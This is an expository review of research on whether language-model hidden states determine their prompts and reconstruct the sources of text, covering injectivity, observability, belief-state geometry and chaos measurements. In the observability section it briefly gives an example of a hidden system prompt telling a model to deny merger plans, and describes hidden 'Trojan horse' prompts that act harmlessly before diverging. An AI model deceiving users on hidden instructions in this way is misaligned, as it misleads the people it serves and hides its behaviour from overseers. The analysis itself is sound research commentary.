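Neither experiment tests the theorem's main claim, which concerns the last state alone. That state has to be different for every possible prompt. When there is a state for every position, each one only has to be different for each token that could follow a known beginning. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of a prompt from the last state alone to future work.

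### Margins and rounding

The *margin* of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two of them. von Strauss shows that no two states can meet if each moves by less than half the margin. If the states can move by half the margin or more, the two closest ones can meet at their midpoint. Nikolaou and colleagues similarly prove that SIPIT still recovers the prompt if the error in each hidden state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of possible next tokens.

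Over all possible prompts, the margin has to become tiny once the prompts are long. Suppose the states of all prompts of $T$ tokens lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, in $d$ dimensions, and have margin $m$. Balls of radius $m/2$ around these states don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $R+m/2$. Comparing the volumes gives

$$|\mathcal V|^T\le\Bigl(1+\frac{2R}{m}\Bigr)^{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le\frac{2R}{|\mathcal V|^{T/d}-1}.$$

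For Llama 3.1 8B ($d=4096$), the margin under any choice of weights is at most about $R/64{,}000$ at 4,096 tokens and $R/(8\times10^9)$ at 8,192 tokens.

Ordinary texts are a small part of all possible prompts, and their hidden states may be much better separated. Von Strauss measured this on film reviews and web pages cut to lengths between 16 and 512 tokens. To avoid depending on a single pair, the study used the 1st percentile of the distances from each state to its nearest neighbour. Relative to the average norm of the state vectors, this margin remained fairly stable as the prompts grew longer.

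A second measure did shrink as prompts got longer. It is the distance between two hidden states divided by the number of positions at which their prompts differ, again taken near the bottom of the range. Von Strauss interprets the decline as a sign that models compress long contexts more strongly. But the estimate uses randomly chosen pairs of texts, which differ at almost every position, so the divisor grows with prompt length. Going from 16 to 512 tokens would reduce the ratio by a factor of about 32 even if the distances stayed the same. Changing one token at a time in long prompts would test whether individual tokens have less effect there.

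Rounding can make different hidden states identical, depending on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits and found no collisions. The smallest distance between states in the last layer even increased, for example from 8.8 to 18.4 in Phi-4-mini. Rounding the weights produces a different network, whose hidden states can still take finely spaced values.

In the other study, von Strauss left the weights unchanged and rounded the hidden states after they were computed. At 8 bits no states collided, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding used one scale per layer, set by the largest entry across that layer's states. If that entry is 75, the 4-bit steps are 10 units wide, and every entry between −5 and 5 becomes zero. A few very large entries can therefore cause most of the smaller ones to be rounded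 to zero. The number of collisions depends on this choice of scale as well as on the model, and a scale that ignored outliers would probably produce fewer.

### From the output to the internal state

A user of a language model typically sees only the tokens it produces, not its weights or hidden states. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* whether these tokens determine the internal state. They treat the state as a window of the last $c$ tokens. At each step, a deterministic rule computes the next token from the window, the new token enters, and the oldest drops out.

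They prove that after $t$ steps the user knows the last $t$ tokens in the window, and that after $c$ steps the user knows all of it. The proof is simple because the window consists of tokens the user has just read. The hidden states are functions of the window, so anyone who also has the weights can calculate them. Reconstruction theory was designed for cases where an observer has to infer something the output leaves out, and the user doesn't have to do that here.

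The result concerns the current state, not the initial one. Suppose a model has a window of three tokens and always outputs "yes". After three steps the window contains "yes yes yes" whatever the prompt was, so the user knows the current state exactly but can't recover the prompt from the output. Control engineers call the ability to recover the current state reconstructibility, and reserve the term observability for recovering the initial state. Liu and colleagues obtain both properties when the user can also see the original prompt.

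The argument assumes that the model recomputes everything from the current window. Some programs drop the oldest token but keep the stored keys and values of the remaining tokens instead of recomputing them. Above the first layer, those keys and values can depend on the dropped token, so two runs with the same visible window can have different internal states.

A system prompt, which the provider places before the user's text, removes the guarantee more directly, because it influences every output but never appears among the visible tokens. For example, the system prompts "Answer politely" and "Answer politely, and deny any plans for a merger" could lead to exactly the same conversation as long as nobody mentions a merger, even though the hidden states differ throughout.

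Liu and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can fail if the model feeds a continuous vector back to itself instead of a token. They construct a model whose internal vector can vary within a certain region while its visible output stays constant, so a user who sees only the output can't tell where in the region the model started. If the user could also read the vector, the bookkeeping argument would apply to it just as it does to tokens.

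Two runs of a model can produce the same text for many steps even though their hidden states differ at every step. For example, a model might have one hidden number $z$. At each step, it prints "fine" if $z$ is below 1 and "stop" otherwise, then doubles $z$. If $z$ starts at 0, it stays at 0 and the model prints "fine" forever. If $z$ starts at 0.001, it grows to 0.002, 0.004 and so on, and the first ten tokens are still "fine". At the eleventh step $z$ is 1.024, and the model prints "stop".

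If $z$ had started at $10^{-30}$, the two runs would have agreed for 100 tokens, so no fixed number of matching tokens proves that two internal states are the same. If the model halved $z$ at each step instead of doubling it, the difference would never appear in the text. Liu and colleagues call a hidden prompt a Trojan horse if it produces the same output as a harmless one up to a certain step and then diverges.

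The user would learn much more from the probabilities than from the tokens. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the proof of Nikolaou and colleagues to the model's next-token distribution. For almost all weights, any two different prompts produce different probabilities, even if they differ only in a hidden system prompt. The extension only has to add an output matrix that gives the two prompts different probabilities after the softmax. The result doesn't cover a continuous hidden value like $z$, because it assumes a finite set of prompts.

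This is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, because picking a token discards most of the information in the probabilities. Suppose the token "yes" has probability 0.90 under one system prompt and 0.91 under another. A model that always picks the most probable token prints "yes" in both cases. If it samples instead, a user who knows both probabilities needs about 14,000 samples to identify the prompt with an error rate of about 2 percent.

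Hu and colleagues tried to recover hidden prompts from such samples. They used a system prompt to tell a model to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. With 10,000 of these continuations and access to the same model, they searched for the system prompt that made the continuations most probable. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they found named the right animal. It did not reproduce the original wording, so here too the search did not find the unique answer that the theory guarantees exists.

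### Presence, format and use

Nikolaou and colleagues consider injectivity a sound foundation for probing, in which researchers train a separate model to recover some property from hidden states. They write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct for exact hidden states, but then a successful probe provides no evidence that the information is there, because injectivity already guarantees it.

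To see this, let $g(s)$ be any property of a prompt $s$, and let $F$ be the injective map from prompts to hidden states. Then

$$g(s)=g\bigl(F^{-1}(r)\bigr),\qquad r=F(s),$$

so the property is a function of the hidden state $r$. This holds for the language of the prompt, for whether it contains an even number of commas, and for the best estimate of the source's state that anyone could make from the text. It holds equally for a network with random weights. A claim that a transformer "contains" a reconstruction of its source is therefore empty unless it also specifies the format of the reconstruction or what the model does with it.

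Format matters because some readers are much weaker than others. Suppose a prompt contains two yes-or-no answers, and the hidden state stores each as 1 or −1. These numbers determine whether the answers agree, but no linear reader can classify all four combinations correctly. If the network also stores their product, a linear reader can check its sign. The product adds no information about the prompt, but it makes agreement much easier for the reader and later layers to use.

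If a linear reader does better on the hidden states than on a suitable baseline, its success shows something about how those states format information. Useful baselines are the raw input and an untrained network of the same design, which Ostrow and colleagues included. Success with a sufficiently powerful nonlinear reader shows less, because the reader might compute the answer itself.

Even information in a convenient format may have little influence on the output. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, compares the directions in which the hidden states of different prompts differ with the directions to which the next-token prediction is sensitive. If a small change $\delta$ is added to the hidden state, the prediction shifts on average by about

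$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,$$

measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the prediction is in each direction.

Bell's comparison gives a number that equals 1 when the two patterns match and grows as they diverge. Suppose there are only two directions, one with 90 percent of the sensitivity and 10 percent of the differences between prompts, and the other with the reverse. The number is then $1/(\sqrt{0.9\cdot0.1}+\sqrt{0.1\cdot0.9})^2$, or about 2.8. In the five pretrained models that Bell tested, the number ranged from 1.7 to 9.3, so the directions that best distinguish prompts are not generally the ones that matter most for the prediction.

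Sensitivity to small changes does not fully measure how much a model uses a direction in its hidden state. In Mistral-7B, Bell removed the 128 most sensitive directions from the hidden state at a middle layer, and the next-token distribution diverged from the original by only 0.06 nats. Keeping only those 128 of the 4,096 directions made it diverge by several nats. Bell estimated the directions from just 200 examples, and they were not stable when the sample was split in half, so these figures may not describe the directions to which the model is actually most sensitive.

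Researchers usually test whether a model uses a property by intervening, for example by changing that property in the hidden state and checking whether the output responds. But the extension by Hu and colleagues implies that, with unlimited precision, almost every network changes its probabilities at least slightly when any token of the prompt changes. Some effect on the output is therefore as unavoidable as the property's presence in the hidden state. To show that the model uses the property, researchers have to show that the effect is large enough to matter and goes in the direction expected from the change. In some of the forecasting models that Yang and colleagues tested, the effect did not go in the expected direction.

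"Observability" also has a newer meaning, which concerns how easily information can be read from the hidden states. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses the word for how well a linear probe can predict a model's error on each token from its hidden states, beyond what can be predicted from the model's confidence and the length of the hidden-state vector. The probe is given the internal state, whereas observability in the original sense requires inferring that state from the outputs. A model could be observable in either sense without being observable in the other.

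In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between the reader's score and the error fell from 0.549 to 0.282 once Carmichael controlled for confidence and vector length. In the Pythia family, models with 24 layers and 16 heads reached only about 0.10, while other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Carmichael describes this as training erasing the signal in some architectures. But if the hidden states still determine the prompt, they also determine the expected error after it. In that case the signal is still present, and training has only left the study's probes unable to read it.

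## What is there to reconstruct when the source is random?

The reconstruction theorems mostly concern sources whose present state determines their future. In text, the past determines only the probabilities of what comes next. After "The doctor told her to", a story can continue with "rest", "come back on Monday" or many other phrases, and nothing earlier in the story determines which. The version of Takens's theorem for random inputs doesn't help, because it assumes the observer knows those inputs. A reader can still work out the probability of each continuation, and the theory of prediction describes what the reader has to remember to do so.

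### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A *hidden Markov model* is a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at every step, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The *belief state* is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows the model but sees only the tokens, assigns to the hidden states.

Suppose there are two hidden states, each of which persists with probability 0.9. The first emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3, and otherwise they emit a 0. An observer starts with even odds and sees a 1. The first state would have produced it more often, so its probability rises to

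$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}=0.727.$$

The source may then switch states. It is now in the first state if it was there and stayed, or if it was in the second and moved, so the probability of the first state is $0.727\times0.9+0.273\times0.1=0.682$. The observer's probability that the next token is a 1 has risen from 0.55 to 0.641.

A single formula covers both steps. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ is the old belief, the new one is

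$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.03&0.27\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In this example the observer never learns the hidden state. Even an endless run of 1s raises the probability of the first state only to 0.851, because the source could always have just switched. An observer can reconstruct only the belief, which is enough for prediction.

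### Separating and merging histories

Beliefs depend on a particular model of the source, and many models can produce the same text. *Causal states* avoid this dependence by grouping histories directly. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other.

For example, a source could emit a 0, a 1 and a random bit in a repeating cycle. A stretch of 300 tokens can start at any of the three steps and contains 100 random bits, so there are about $4\times10^{30}$ possible texts. An ideal predictor only has to track which step comes next, so it can sort these texts into three causal states and discard the random bits.

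This idea shares an origin with delay embedding. James Crutchfield was one of four researchers who proposed reconstruction from measurements in 1980, and he later helped develop *computational mechanics*, the theory of causal states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) describe computational mechanics as a formalism that began with the limits of predicting chaotic systems.

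For a deterministic source with exact readings, the two ideas can coincide. On the circle with a step of 30 degrees, two histories of cosines give the same prediction exactly when they end at the same angle, so the causal states are the angles. The two ideas differ for the doubling map. If the starting point is uniformly random, the future sequence of lower and upper halves is a series of fair coin tosses whatever the record so far, so there is only one causal state, although the map's own state can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

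A delay embedding must map different states of the source to different points, whereas a belief state is the same for any histories whose differences no longer matter for predicting the future. A perfect predictor of the 0, 1, random source could therefore discard nearly everything that an injective map of the source's texts would have to preserve.

### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on the output of a hidden Markov model would represent the belief states in its residual stream, and that a linear reader could recover them. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. In the blog post where the team first reported the result, each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own token 85 percent of the time.

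A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token pulls every belief towards one corner, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. The next token does the same to that copy. After many tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal of copies within copies.

The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues recorded the final layer's hidden state $a$ for every possible input at every position, calculated the correct belief $b$, and fitted

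$$b\approx Wa+c$$

by least squares. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

Given 64 numbers, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A fit to 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

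These controls don't separate beliefs from next-token predictions. In Mess3, the probability of a state's own token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in that state, so a model that predicts the next-token probabilities correctly already has the beliefs in another form. Finding the beliefs in a linear format is still informative, because the output layer needs the logarithms of the probabilities, which are not a linear function of the beliefs.

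A second source, RRXOR, addresses this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who sees it from an unknown starting point can have 36 different beliefs about its state, many of which give the same odds for the next token. Distances between the beliefs read from the transformer corresponded well to distances between the true beliefs, but much less well to distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens.

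However, no single layer contained all the RRXOR beliefs. The regression succeeded only when it used every layer at once, which also gave it several times as many inputs. Shai and colleagues explain that a transformer can drop a distinction before the output if the next token doesn't depend on it. A later position can still use attention to retrieve what it needs from lower layers. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves a related result, that for some sources a next-token predictor can pass its output layer a vector that isn't a belief state.

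### Would any good predictor look like this?

The explainer *Why Would Belief-States Have A Fractal Structure* (2024) points out that the fractal comes from Bayesian updating, so anything that correctly tracks the hidden state of Mess3 has beliefs that form this pattern, whether it is a transformer, another network or a person. On this view, finding the fractal in a transformer's activations shows only that the probabilities of the three states can be read linearly from those activations.

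Shai and colleagues consider this generality a strength. They expect the same geometry in other architectures and cite work that found it in recurrent networks. They chose Mess3 because a network is unlikely to match such an intricate shape by accident. They also argue that linear readability isn't inevitable, since a hand-built transformer predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing belief states linearly.

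This reply answers the charge that the result is trivial, but making it means accepting that the geometry comes from the prediction task. The geometry is therefore not evidence for a special correspondence between attention and delay embedding. The experiments tested only whether the results of the update formula are present in the network. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network carries out the formula.

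### How attention approximates the update

The update formula is recursive, because each belief depends on the one before. A single attention layer can't work this way, since it processes all earlier positions at once and adds up what they contribute. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best approximation under this constraint would be. They proposed that attention starts from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing, and adds a separate correction for each token:

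$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\bigl[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\bigr].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$.

In the example with two hidden states, a new 1 adds 0.182 to the belief in the first state, and this effect is multiplied by 0.8 at each further step. The sum is exactly right after a single 1. After two 1s in a row it gives 0.827, when the correct belief is 0.781. After four it gives 1.037, which isn't a possible probability, when the correct belief is 0.841. A later part of the network has to convert these sums into the correct beliefs.

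Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The hidden states after attention formed a different fractal, close to the one that the formula predicts, and the feed-forward layer warped it into the correct belief geometry. The attention weights hardly depended on which tokens appeared. They were multiplied by $1-3x$ for each step back in the sequence, where $x$ is the probability of switching to each of the other states. With $x=0.15$, a token five places back gets 5 percent of the weight of the latest one.

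If $x$ is above 1/3, this factor is negative, because the source is then more likely to move to each of the other states than to stay where it is. Attention weights can't alternate in sign, so the formula implies that one head will fail and two can succeed, which is what happened in the trained models. The same limit stopped a single head from reproducing the softer spring in the experiment by Duthé and colleagues.

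These findings concern how attention specifically approximates the beliefs, so a generic Bayesian predictor wouldn't explain them. But the prediction comes from the source's transition matrix and the form of attention, without using Takens's theorem. It is also most accurate when each state emits its own token 20 to 60 percent of the time, whereas the original Mess3 experiment used 85 percent.

### Several sources at once

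Ordinary text must have far more possible hidden states than any residual stream has dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a network could manage with fewer dimensions. They ran five small sources in parallel and combined their outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data showed that there were five sources. Each source had a three-dimensional state. A joint belief about all five varies in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only $5\times2=10$.

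At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variation in the hidden states, but by the end it took only 11. The joint representation would have needed 135. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, but models with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain why the model used the smaller representation.

The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the five sources depend on each other, and keeping a separate belief about each source loses information. The networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was high, they later expanded into more dimensions to recover the lost information.

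The experiment shows that the network keeps the sources separate. It can't show whether the network stores more about each source than the next prediction requires, because in these sources, as in Mess3, each belief corresponds to one set of next-token probabilities.

### Models trained on text

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary prose, so researchers use sequences from sources whose hidden states are known. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave sequences from hidden Markov models to language models trained on ordinary data. The language models' predictions usually approached the ideal ones as the context grew. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe could recover the correct beliefs about the hidden states almost perfectly from most layers.

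Dai and colleagues tested whether the model used these beliefs by copying parts of the hidden state from one sequence into a run on another and checking whether the prediction changed to match. It did in the middle and later layers. In the first few layers, even replacing the whole vector failed when the source changed state slowly and its tokens were noisy, although the beliefs were already readable there. The beliefs were also readable in OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well, but no replacement produced the expected change.

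They then compared the beliefs with the internal quantities of simpler algorithms. A predictor that learns weights for a short window of recent tokens matched best across conditions. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal beliefs from a finite window, even where a longer memory would help. Being able to read beliefs from a model therefore doesn't imply that it performs Bayesian updating, because a good enough approximation also makes them readable.

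Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the hidden states followed a curve, and moving a state in a straight line from one end towards the other gave predictions that were too spread out. Sarfati and colleagues take this as evidence against a globally linear representation. But in a space of beliefs, the point halfway between "the mean is 300" and "the mean is 700" is an even split between the two, not certainty that the mean is 500. A curve like this is therefore compatible with linearly readable beliefs.

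In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to prose and added a hidden variable to it. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its hidden states in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each new token, the active direction moved to a neighbour on the ring with probability 0.05 and otherwise stayed the same. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on these documents alone.

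A linear reader recovered the ideal beliefs about the active direction from this transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the correct direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for an ideal observer. A control transformer, trained on documents that used the same eight directions but could switch from one to any of the other seven, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on having learned the ring structure. The difference of 0.08 probably does, because it disappeared in the part of each document before the first switch, where the ring structure can't help.

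The average hidden states for the eight directions also showed a trace of the ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders of the directions, the true one fitted best, but it did not stand out in either control model. Jerpelea describes this evidence as correlational.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an existing model with no planted structure. A sparse autoencoder splits hidden states into many directions, each active in only a few contexts. Levinson looked for groups of directions whose combined activity filled a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs would, and selected 13. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test.

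There were only three controls, and if five of the 16 groups passed for reasons unrelated to how Levinson chose them, all three controls would still fail about 29 percent of the time. A position that combines several directions also has an advantage over a single direction, whether or not it represents a belief. One group seemed to track grammatical person, and moving the hidden state within its triangle changed the text as expected more often than in any other group. Levinson calls the findings preliminary because no dataset gives the correct beliefs for such variables.

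*Stories in Space* (2026) has the same difficulty. It treats a model's changing impression of a story as probabilities over six emotions, from happiness to disgust, but no known source generates a story's emotions.

### Keeping the text and showing the belief

In exact arithmetic, almost every transformer gives different prompts different hidden states. This is compatible with a predictor merging histories, because one part of a vector can merge them while another keeps them distinct. For the source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, a hidden state could have four entries. Three hold the probabilities of the three steps, and the fourth stores all the random bits so far as the digits of a binary fraction. Two different texts of the same length that have reached the same step agree in the first three entries and differ in the fourth. A linear readout of the first three entries gives the belief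 exactly, and the text can be recovered from the whole vector.

The same entries can even hold both the belief and the text. In the formula of Piotrowski and colleagues, setting $x$ to 0.2 in Mess3 makes each token count 0.4 times as much as the next one. No two texts of the same length then produce the same sum, because older tokens shift the sum by smaller amounts, like later digits in a decimal. The sum's rough position approximates the belief, and its fine detail records the text.

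A regression that recovers beliefs doesn't show that the network has merged different token histories, because the regression can ignore every other difference between the network's hidden states. Dai and colleagues found a clear case in a one-layer transformer they trained on a source with three hidden states. After attention, a linear readout could recover the last eight tokens, and the output matrix was close to the best linear predictor from those tokens. The network's hidden state was almost a delay vector, and the merging happened only in the step from that state to the prediction.

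To detect merging inside a network, researchers would have to compare distances between whole hidden states. With the 0, 1, random source, they could check whether the hidden states form three tight clusters, one for each step, or remain spread out according to earlier random bits that no longer matter.

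## Does the framework make testable predictions about language models?

Finding a source's state in a language model is weak evidence for reconstruction theory in particular, because any good predictor has to estimate that state, and for almost all weights, a transformer's hidden states determine the whole prompt. Stronger evidence would come from a falsifiable prediction, made in advance, that the theory implies and simpler accounts don't.

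The theorems have some testable consequences. A certain number of readings is enough for a reconstruction, different instruments give equivalent reconstructions, and quantities such as the attractor's dimension don't depend on the instrument. These consequences suggest four experiments. Language models violate several of the theorems' conditions, so a failed prediction wouldn't refute any theorem, but it would remove a reason for applying the theory to these models.

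### Four candidate tests

If a model reconstructs its source from past readings, decoding should improve sharply once the model has enough readings. Suppose two points move around separate circles, the first by 30 degrees per step and the second by 80, and each line of a text gives the sum of their horizontal positions. With exact readings, the best possible $R^2$ for a linear estimate of the sine of the first point's angle is 0 from the latest reading alone, 0.17 from the latest two, 0.40 from three and 1 from four.

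The threshold depends on the reader. A nonlinear reader needs only three readings for almost every pair of angles, while the general guarantee from Takens's theorem starts at five. Researchers would have to choose the reader and the threshold before seeing any results. *On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm* (2026) analyses one standard way to choose the number of delays from the readings alone. The algorithm finds the nearest neighbour of each delay vector and compares the readings that come next. If these are far apart, the neighbour is false, and the algorithm adds readings to the vectors until few or no false neighbours remain. For the single circle with a step of 30 degrees, 60 and −60 degrees are false neighbours with one reading but not with two, so the algorithm stops at two.

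To run this test on a language model, researchers could give it texts with different numbers of readings and train a probe to recover the angle from its hidden states. Varying the texts works better than restricting attention to the last few positions, because information from further back can still arrive through intermediate layers. They would also have to train the same probe on the raw readings, since its accuracy on those also jumps as readings are added. The informative case is three readings, which nearly always determine the angle, although a linear probe recovers little of it from the raw numbers. If a linear probe does much better on the trained model's hidden states than on either the raw numbers or an untrained network's hidden states, the trained model has done the nonlinear part of the computation.

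A successful test would not support reconstruction theory in particular, because an ideal Bayesian predictor would show the same jump. A failure would also be ambiguous because, as Duthé and colleagues point out, a narrow hidden state may be unable to represent the information in the delays even when there are enough of them.

The framework also makes a more specific prediction about pairs of heads. Researchers could record one number from each of two heads at every position and build delay vectors from each series. If both sets of delay vectors embed the same state, a smooth map leads from each set to the other. Researchers should be able to fit this map on one part of a text and confirm it on the rest.

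However, two heads can pass this test simply because they read the same input. Suppose the input is pure noise, and one head weights the latest two inputs by 2/3 and 1/3, while the other weights them by 3/4 and 1/4. Ten successive outputs of either head determine the other's latest output with an error below 0.03 percent of a typical input. This map is smooth, even though the noise source has no state to reconstruct. Researchers would need to repeat the test with an untrained network on the same text, and with the trained network on shuffled text. Only a result clearly better than both of these controls would suggest that the heads share more than their input.

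Different heads or units should also give the same invariants. If the delay vectors from two of them both embed the attractor, estimates of its dimension and Lyapunov exponents should agree within their errors. Bad estimates can agree too, for instance because both series are too short, so the estimates must also differ from those for artificial series with no attractor.

The last candidate prediction concerns an intervention. Suppose a text reports a train's position at every step. The latest line gives the current position, but working out the speed also requires an earlier position. Removing the attention heads that fetch the previous position should make the speed unreadable but leave the current position readable. Removing other heads with outputs of similar size should not have this effect.

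Cutting the only route for an input damages whatever depends on it, so this result can be expected without reconstruction theory. But the theory adds that one delay can often replace another. The position from two steps back also gives the speed, which is half the distance travelled since then. If other heads still fetch that position, a newly trained probe should be able to recover the speed, even if the model's own later layers can't. An account in which particular heads compute the speed would predict that the new probe fails too.

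No study from 2026 seems to have run any of these four tests on a language model processing ordinary text. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses delays by stacking hidden states with earlier ones. It fits a linear rule that predicts each state from several previous states, then uses the result to rank the input tokens by influence. A useful ranking would show that the linear rule is a good summary, which it could be even if the stacked states didn't form an embedding. Other studies follow a model's hidden states or outputs from step to step and look for signs of a dynamical system, such as predictable movement, chaos or a low dimension.

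### From one sentence to the next

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence while eight models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, reasoned about benchmark questions. This gave about 9,800 trajectories with 40,000 steps in total. The 40 main directions of variation accounted for about half of the variance. They chose 40 as a practical compromise and don't claim that the process stays within those directions.

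A single linear rule predicted the next state from the current one with an $R^2$ of about 0.51. Its errors fell into clusters, which motivated a model that switches between four linear rules. That model reached an $R^2$ of about 0.68 on trajectories it had not seen. The four regimes have been interpreted as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or getting caught in a failing loop.

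A score of 0.51 can arise without dynamics. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part that stays fixed throughout a text, such as its topic, and a part drawn independently for each sentence. If the fixed part accounts for 71.4 percent of the variance, the best linear prediction of the next state from the current one has an $R^2$ of $0.714^2$, or about 0.51. Shuffling the states within each text would leave this score unchanged, so the effect of shuffling on the measured score would show how much that score depends on their order.

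The improvement from 0.51 to 0.68 is also hard to interpret. When Carson and Reisizadeh test their model on other language models and tasks, they compute $R^2$ only for the 40 chosen directions. If the 0.68 also covers only those directions but the 0.51 covers the whole vector, the two scores aren't comparable.

These results concern prediction from hidden states that the researchers could read in full. The trajectories would also be too short for an ordinary delay reconstruction, because they average about five sentences and Takens's theorem requires 81 readings for a 40-dimensional state observed through one number per sentence.

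### Does a small change grow?

In a chaotic system, small differences between trajectories grow exponentially on average, but the trajectories stay within a bounded region. Jaca and colleagues looked for this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They made tiny random changes to the token vectors of a prompt, had the model always choose the most probable token, and compared the runs.

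In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink. The distance jumped when their tokens first differed. Exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly. Jaca and colleagues interpret the jumps as how sensitivity appears in a system with discrete steps. They use the number of tokens before the first difference to measure chaos, with fewer tokens indicating more chaos.

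Near-ties between tokens could produce the same pattern without any exponential growth. Suppose the change to the hidden states stays the same size and alters the choice of token only when the top two have almost equal scores, which happens once in 500 tokens. The runs would then separate after 500 tokens on average, though the number would vary widely.

Varying the size of the initial change could distinguish the two explanations. If near-ties explain the separation, halving the change should roughly double the average wait, from 500 tokens to 1,000. If differences instead grow by 1 percent per token, halving the change should delay the separation by only about 70 tokens, the time it takes a difference to double. This experiment needs a wide range of sizes, but those Jaca and colleagues used span only a factor of two, because smaller changes would disappear in the rounding errors of 16-bit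 arithmetic and larger ones could alter the first token.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. The runs separated almost at once with very short windows and later with long ones. With intermediate windows they never separated, because the altered prompt moved out of range while the generated tokens were still the same. The researchers conclude that attention carries the disturbance forward. This would be true whether or not the model is chaotic, because only attention moves information between positions.

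*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) removes the jumps by feeding continuous "soft" tokens back to the model instead of the single chosen token used in ordinary generation. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the largest Lyapunov exponent is 0.091 per step, so small differences nearly double every seven steps. Over the same 2,000 steps, the most probable token repeats in a seven-step cycle, so the system would look perfectly periodic to someone who saw only those tokens.

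This experiment also comes close to the proposed test of invariants. If the probability of a double line break, recorded once per cycle, is plotted against its value one cycle later, the points lie on a curve with a single hump. The exponent computed from that curve is 0.647 per cycle, within 2 percent of the full system's 0.636, so one measured quantity approximately reproduces an invariant of a much larger state. However, it does not need a longer list of delays to do so, and the loop is smooth, unlike ordinary text generation.

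When a model samples its tokens, two runs from the same prompt can diverge. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, inserted up to 400 tokens of new text in some runs, and sorted the final texts into clusters. Up to about 67 percent of runs with an insertion ended in a different cluster from the paired run without one. But about 35 percent of pairs with no insertion also ended in different clusters, so the insertion accounts for at most about 32 of those 67 percentage points.

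Apparent recovery can also be misleading. When the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36 percent of runs with a 400-token insertion left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end, compared with about half when it kept the full history. Kaplanski notes that the program with the shorter memory had usually deleted the inserted text by then. The lower figure therefore may not be evidence of an attractor that pulls the text back.

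### Estimating a dimension

A low-dimensional attractor would be a good reason to try delay embedding on a language model. The usual estimate of an attractor's dimension is the *correlation dimension*. If the fraction of pairs of points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other grows like $\varepsilon^d$ for small $\varepsilon$, the correlation dimension is $d$.

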